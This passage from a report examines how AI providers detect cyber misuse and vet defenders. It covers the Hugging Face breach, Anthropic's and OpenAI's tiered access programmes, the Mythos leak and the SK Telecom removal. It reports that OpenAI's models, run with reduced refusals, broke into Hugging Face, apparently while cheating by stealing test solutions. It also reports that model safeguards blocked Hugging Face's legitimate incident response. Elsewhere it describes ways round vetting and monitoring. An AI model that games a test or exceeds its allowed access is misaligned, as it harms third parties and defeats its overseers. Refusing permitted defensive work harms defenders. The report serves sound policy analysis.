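A second check can help a great deal. Before any check, the odds that a given user is malicious are 1 to 9,999. A flag multiplies those odds by

95% / 1% = 95,

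which makes them 95 to 9,999. If a second check is equally accurate and makes its mistakes independently, it multiplies the odds by 95 again. They become 9,025 to 9,999, or about 47%.

It is hard to make the two checks independent. Suppose 2,000 of the innocent users flagged by the first check are security researchers whose work looks like an attack, and the second check wrongly flags half of them. It still flags only 1% of the other 7,999 innocent users.

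| What triggers a flag | Attackers flagged | Innocent users flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One check | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| Two independent checks | 90 | 100 | 47% |
| Three independent checks | 86 | 1 | 99% |
| Two checks that both tend to mistake researchers for attackers | 90 | 1,080 | 8% |

Requiring more checks to agree also lets more attackers escape: five with one check, about ten with two and 14 with three.

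The second check should therefore use different information from the first. Another classifier reading the same request will probably make the same mistake about a researcher, but proof of where the researcher works might correct it. When OpenAI flags a chat as a possible cybersecurity risk, it already tells the user how to apply for verified access, so a false alarm can lead to an application instead of a ban.

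### Hugging Face's blocked evidence

In July 2026, an AI agent broke into part of Hugging Face's infrastructure and spread through several internal systems over a weekend. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company had a log of more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions. It wanted AI agents to reconstruct the attack from the log, list the credentials the attacker had touched and separate real damage from decoys.

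The staff first tried leading models through commercial APIs. They had to submit large amounts of real attack commands and malicious code, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests. They then ran GLM-5.2 on the company's own machines, which kept the attacker's data and the exposed credentials inside the company. The AI analysis took hours instead of the usual days.

Hugging Face did not at first name the models that refused. Fortune (2026) reports that a later account named Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which "refused a large part of that work".

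SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* explains that OpenAI's own models broke into Hugging Face during an internal OpenAI test of their hacking ability, for which OpenAI had deliberately reduced their refusals. When Hugging Face published its first account, it didn't know whether the attacker had used a jailbroken API model or an unrestricted open-weight one. Hugging Face believes the models were trying to cheat by stealing the test's solutions, according to its later summary, quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). So the case doesn't show an outside attacker getting past an API's safeguards, or using a downloaded model because it lacked safeguards.

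The case does show that safeguards can block the victim of an attack while it is responding. How often this happens is unknown. Hugging Face doesn't say how long the refusals delayed its work, or whether it had applied for any of the programmes that give defenders fewer restrictions. It wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures" on commercial models, and advised other defenders to have their own model tested and ready before an attack. A hospital would find that advice harder to follow than a company whose business is hosting models.

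Other defenders have had similar trouble. Krell of Suzu Labs told SC Media that he still used Claude Opus 4.6 for security work because newer models increasingly refused to analyse exploit code. He is only one practitioner, but the model he settled for did far worse than Mythos in Anthropic's Firefox test.

### Checking defenders in advance

A provider can avoid some of these false alarms through vetted access, which lets it decide whom to trust before they need help.

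Most such programmes have tiers. To set them, a provider weighs how dangerous a model's abilities are against how well a defender could use and guard them, and how many other people depend on that defender's security. A provider can offer a weak model to everyone. For a stronger one, it might begin with companies that have good security and write software used by millions. For the most dangerous abilities, it would refuse access by default and make a few exceptions. Refusing everyone is also risky, because attackers may get similar abilities elsewhere and find defenders unprepared.

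#### Project Glasswing

Anthropic's Project Glasswing is meant for organisations whose software many others depend on. In June 2026, Anthropic added roughly 150 organisations from more than 15 countries, including operators of power, water, healthcare and communications systems. It estimates that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. New partners must meet Anthropic's security requirements before they get access.

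Partners get Mythos without the public model's cyber safeguards. Anthropic's 30-day retention rule should cover their traffic too, although it exempts some organisations. By August, Anthropic was working with the US government to expand access further, focusing on organisations that protect critical infrastructure and meet strict security standards.

#### The Cyber Verification Program

Anthropic opened a broader route in the spring. Its early application form, *Cyber Use Case*, excluded organisations whose traffic Anthropic did not keep. At first, all approved users had the same level of access, with fewer restrictions on some Opus and Sonnet models. According to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, the company replaced this single level with three tiers on 6 October 2026 and added Mythos models.

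| Tier | Who can apply | Work it unlocks | Most users per organisation | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Responding to attacks, analysing malicious software, checking whether reported flaws are real | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Organisations | Simulated attacks with the target's permission, exploit development | 75 | Two weeks, but reviews were taking longer |
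| Specialized Access | Organisations | Authorised testing of critical systems such as power grids and bank transfers | 25 | None; the US government takes part in the review |

Defense Access would have covered the work Hugging Face needed to do in July. But a company would have to apply before an attack, because if it applied on the first day of one, it might wait through the weekend for an answer.

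Anthropic still forbids some activities in every tier, including extortion, mass destruction of data and any request with a stated malicious purpose. It normally keeps members' data to watch for misuse, and its default rules require people to review automated safety flags. Members with an exemption can use the programme for internal work without Anthropic keeping their data. Anthropic also plans to let eligible organisations store the records in cloud systems that they control, which would partly address Hugging Face's concern about sensitive evidence leaving its own machines.

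#### Trusted Access for Cyber and Daybreak

OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber had three levels in May 2026: the ordinary GPT-5.5, the same model with fewer refusals for verified defenders, and GPT-5.5-Cyber for a limited group protecting critical infrastructure. OpenAI trained the Cyber version mainly to refuse less often, and did not expect it to be much better at hacking than GPT-5.5. Verified defenders could get help finding flaws, analysing malicious software and testing patches, but OpenAI still meant to block them from using the model to steal credentials or attack other people's systems. It promised closer monitoring and stronger identity checks for the Cyber version.

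The programme is now called Daybreak and has two tiers, Blue and Red. Blue covers defensive work such as checking reported flaws and responding to attacks, while Red adds authorised simulated attacks and controlled vulnerability research. By the end of November, adults could apply for Blue individually, but OpenAI accepted applications for Red only from organisations, though it had made a few exceptions. Access to GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised model, requires a further approval.

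Daybreak keeps the ordinary safeguards on by default, so an administrator has to give selected staff or projects access, and the user has to switch that access on. Members may not resell access or build it into a product for their customers. Approval does not exempt them from OpenAI's usual data retention.

### Which defenders are left out?

Anthropic and OpenAI both give individuals less access than organisations. Individuals can join Anthropic's Defense Access, which includes its Mythos models, but Anthropic reserves exploit development for organisations. OpenAI limits them by model instead. Individuals with Daybreak Blue get fewer refusals on older models such as GPT-5.6 Sol and some GPT-6 models, but for GPT-6.2 Astra they get the same safeguards as everyone else.

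Independent researchers have found many important flaws, including some in software whose makers have no security team. An experienced researcher working alone may know more about exploits than most of a company's approved staff, but can't apply for Anthropic's middle tier. Small testing firms can apply, but if they lack a recognised accreditation or similar proof, Anthropic requires at least a year of business registration, two testers with offensive-security certificates and recent evidence of work for clients. A one-person consultancy can't meet the two-tester requirement.

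Some defenders may not need to use the model themselves. In August, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced that business customers could have Mythos 5 scan their code for flaws and suggest patches. They can't give the model other instructions, so they can't ask it to turn a flaw into an exploit. Anthropic is also working with security companies to use Mythos in their products, and has set aside $35 million in credits for organisations that help secure open-source software.

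This gives attackers less than direct access would, but it doesn't remove the dual-use problem. A description of a flaw helps an attacker, and so does a patch that nobody has installed yet. Anthropic says customers should scan only code they own. But anyone can lawfully have a copy of open-source software, so someone posing as a customer could look for flaws in a library that thousands of other companies use. They would still have to write the exploit with another model or by hand.

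Security companies can also use vetted access on a client's behalf. Anthropic requires the security company's staff to review the results and doesn't let the client prompt the model or see its raw output. A hospital without a security team could benefit if it can afford the service. A volunteer who maintains a free software library probably can't afford it, and would depend on credits or on someone else scanning the code.

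### Getting into a vetted programme dishonestly

Vetting stops novices more reliably than organised attackers. A hobbyist probably has no testing firm, certified colleagues or clients who will vouch for them. A criminal group with $1 million and time to plan could set up a real company, and a state could ask an existing company to apply on its behalf. Applicants could also lie about some of Anthropic's requirements, because it relies on organisations that want Red Team Access to attest that they have background checks and controls on their devices and networks.

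Even so, an attacker who applies has to give the provider a name, a business record and a team it can investigate later. Rejected applicants can reapply after seven days. This helps honest people who sent the wrong document, but it also lets an attacker learn what gets approved.

Attackers who pass vetting are harder to detect, because vetted users routinely do things that would look suspicious in an ordinary account. If five of 10,000 vetted users are attackers and a detector wrongly flags 20% of the honest ones, only about one flag in 400 is correct, even if the detector catches all five attackers. The provider would learn more from checking whether each target had agreed to be tested than from looking for exploits.

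Attackers can skip the application by stealing an approved account, so OpenAI and Anthropic have both tightened their rules. OpenAI checks individuals' identities and account protections, such as hardware security keys. It accepts an organisation's API requests to GPT-6 Cyber only from internet addresses the organisation has listed in advance, so a stolen API key alone isn't enough. Anthropic limited API keys in Defense Access to seven days and set 15 December 2026 as the date to stop accepting them. Members will then need short-lived credentials and a login method that resists phishing. In Anthropic's developer console, the two higher tiers already require members to turn off API keys.

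These measures would have hindered the activist who ran a month-long campaign on stolen keys. They do less against an employee who logs in normally and misuses the access. OpenAI may verify a company as a whole instead of checking each employee, which leaves the company to decide which employees to trust.

The risk from insiders grows with the number of users. If each person has an independent 0.1% chance of misusing or sharing access in a year, the chance that at least one of 75 users does so is about 7%. For 3,000 users, it is about 95%. Limiting each organisation to 75 users helps, but a programme with 40 such organisations would still have 3,000 users.

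#### Mythos leaks on its first day

Bloomberg reported that unauthorised users accessed Claude Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it, according to a summary in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). The users belonged to a private chat group, and one of them worked for an Anthropic contractor. They used that person's access and guessed where the model was with the help of information about Anthropic's practices that had leaked from Mercor, an AI training company.

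The group reportedly used Mythos for harmless tasks such as making simple websites. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* says the group avoided hacking requests so that Anthropic wouldn't notice. If so, the threat of monitoring kept the group from using the model's most dangerous ability, but not from using the model. The members still had access when Bloomberg published its report, about two weeks after the announcement. Anthropic said it was investigating "a report", which suggests, but doesn't prove, that it learned of the problem from outside.

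The leak is a poor test of how well Anthropic chose its Glasswing partners, because the group got in through a contractor's environment. The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* reports that Anthropic had found no sign of access to its own systems. There is also no report that the group copied the weights, so Anthropic could still cut off the group's access.

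David Lindner, the head of security at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a leak was "bound to happen" because thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access. He also concluded that China must already have got in, but the only evidence he gave was how easily a chat group had done it. His stronger, more general point is that vetting more defenders helps more of them fix flaws but also creates more accounts that somebody can steal or share.

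Vetted access is supposed to give defenders a head start. Commey's formula for the chance that they finish before attackers catch up doesn't account for leaks from vetted users, so the real chance would be lower if such leaks reached serious attackers.

### Disagreement over a vetted partner

Governments and providers may also disagree about whom to trust. SK Telecom, a South Korean phone company, had access to Mythos through Project Glasswing. According to WIRED's reporting, summarised in The Decoder's *Alleged China ties at SK Telecom alarmed US officials*, the White House asked Anthropic to remove the company because of alleged ties to China, and Anthropic immediately did so. SK Telecom denied the ties, although its parent group does considerable business in China and once held a stake in a state-owned Chinese carrier.

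None of this shows that SK Telecom misused the model. US officials saw a risk in its business connections, while Anthropic had accepted it as a partner whose security mattered to many people. A phone network can be both an important target and a possible route for foreign spies, and providers can't decide which should count for more by checking a customer's identity.

The dispute soon led to every user temporarily losing access to Mythos and Fable 5. The Trump administration ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from both models, including immigrants living in the United States. Slashdot's *The Korean Telecom Giant At the Center of Anthropic's Mythos Controversy* relays WIRED's account that Anthropic decided it would be hard to check users' nationality while protecting their privacy. It switched the models off for everyone, so even American defenders who had passed every check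 couldn't use them until Anthropic restored access.
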